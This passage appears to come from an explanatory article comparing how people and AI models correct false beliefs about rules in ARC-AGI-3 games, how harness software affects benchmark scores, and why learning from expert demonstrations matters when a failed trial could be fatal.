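The correction rates, 73% for people and 76% for the models, are hard to compare. The models wrote down their reasoning, notes and code, which contain many explicit statements that a researcher can check, while people speaking aloud left much unsaid. This may partly explain why the models had about five recorded false conclusions per run and people had only one in every ten runs. People's correction rate is also based on just 15 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 48% to 89%.

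Both rates come only from players who finished their games. Anyone who gave up because of a false belief would be left out, so the true share of errors that people correct may be lower.

The study doesn't sort the false conclusions that persisted by subject. In both people and models, false conclusions persisted more often than other kinds of error, though the models' seven errors are too few for a firm comparison.

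| Kind of error | People: no correction seen | Models: no correction seen |
|---|---|---|
| False conclusion about a rule | 4 of 15 (27%) | 142 of 593 (24%) |
| Attempt that missed its goal | 86 of 1,002 (9%) | 94 of 822 (11%) |
| Slip, such as clicking beside a button | 2 of 136 (1%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

A likely reason is that players see a failed attempt straight away, while a false belief about a rule may never cause one. All these players won despite their remaining errors. For example, the belief that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change is too narrow, like the "up by two" guess. A player who always moved the shape first would get the expected result every time.

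Learners can also see the evidence without understanding it. After a rule first took effect in their game, people took an average of about 91 actions to show that they had understood it, while the models with added software took about 24.

A learner can even lose a correct belief. The researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised when it ran with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it abandoned 4 of 132. The second set of runs left much less evidence of what the model believed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

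### How the best systems now score

The official ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. It reports that the best verified score on the main test set was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July.

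By November, AI models had essentially solved the test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in its *Results* table.

The software around a model greatly affects its score. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September model scored at best 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with the version that preserved its reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives later scores for the standard software: 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

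Some of this software makes the model test its beliefs systematically. In Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, the model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. With a combination of two Claude models, Schema scored about 99% on the public games. A contradiction with the record shows up as a failed check, so the model is less likely to overlook it. But a program can agree with the whole record and still be wrong about actions the model has never tried.

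High scores show that these systems can learn quickly from their own trials, but they measure only the policy, so a player can earn 100% with a false belief that never affects its moves. The games are also unusually forgiving. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and limited in scope, and a player who makes a bad move can restart the level.

### When a trial costs too much

Outside such games, a failed trial may do damage that nobody can undo. Suppose the right-hand corridor contains an open lift shaft instead of a wall, and anyone who walks in dies. As before, a walk to the left earns 3 points and a walk along an open short cut earns 6. With n walks left, going left every time earns 3n. Going right earns 6n if the corridor is open and nothing if it isn't, so the learner should go right only if:

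6np > 3n, or p > 1/2

The number of walks cancels out. A long future gave the learner good reason to test even an unlikely short cut with the wall, but it no longer strengthens the case for testing with the shaft, because a fatal mistake would end that future. The true threshold should be higher still, since this calculation counts death only as a loss of future points.

A learner that is 90% sure the corridor is open will walk in. If it is wrong, it discovers its error but can't use what it has learned.

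Watching an expert can prevent this. Suppose the learner knows that the expert would use an open short cut 90% of the time and would never enter a shaft. The expert is then ten times as likely to walk left if there is a shaft as if the corridor is open. After the learner sees one walk to the left, the probability that the corridor is open falls from 90% to 47%. That is already below the threshold, so the learner stays out even though it hasn't confirmed that there is a shaft. After two walks, the probability is 8%.

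Demonstrations also show which actions are safe. If experts have performed an action 1,000 times without an accident, the learner can be 95% confident that the risk per attempt is below 0.3%. To collect the same evidence itself, it would have to take the risk 1,000 times. Random experiments, which worked well for the simulated scientists, are especially dangerous here. If one action in 50 is fatal, a learner that tries 100 actions at random has an 87% chance of choosing a fatal one.

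Demonstrations reduce the danger of a first attempt but don't remove it, because the expert's safety record applies only to the action as the expert performs it. A beginner may handle a snake or a saw differently, and repeated watching can make people overestimate how well they would do.

The damage a trial can do also depends on its size. With the balancing robot, a small departure from the expert's gain was enough to expose the learner's error without knocking the robot over. Abbeel and Ng chose not to let their helicopter explore deliberately because it might crash. A teacher who is ready to take over can make larger tests possible if there is time to step in.

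A learner that avoids every dangerous test will keep taking the long way round if it wrongly fears a shaft in the corridor. It may be able to check for the shaft without walking in. If it throws a stone into the corridor and hears the stone land almost at once, it has evidence of a floor there, which neither the expert's walks to the left nor its own could provide.
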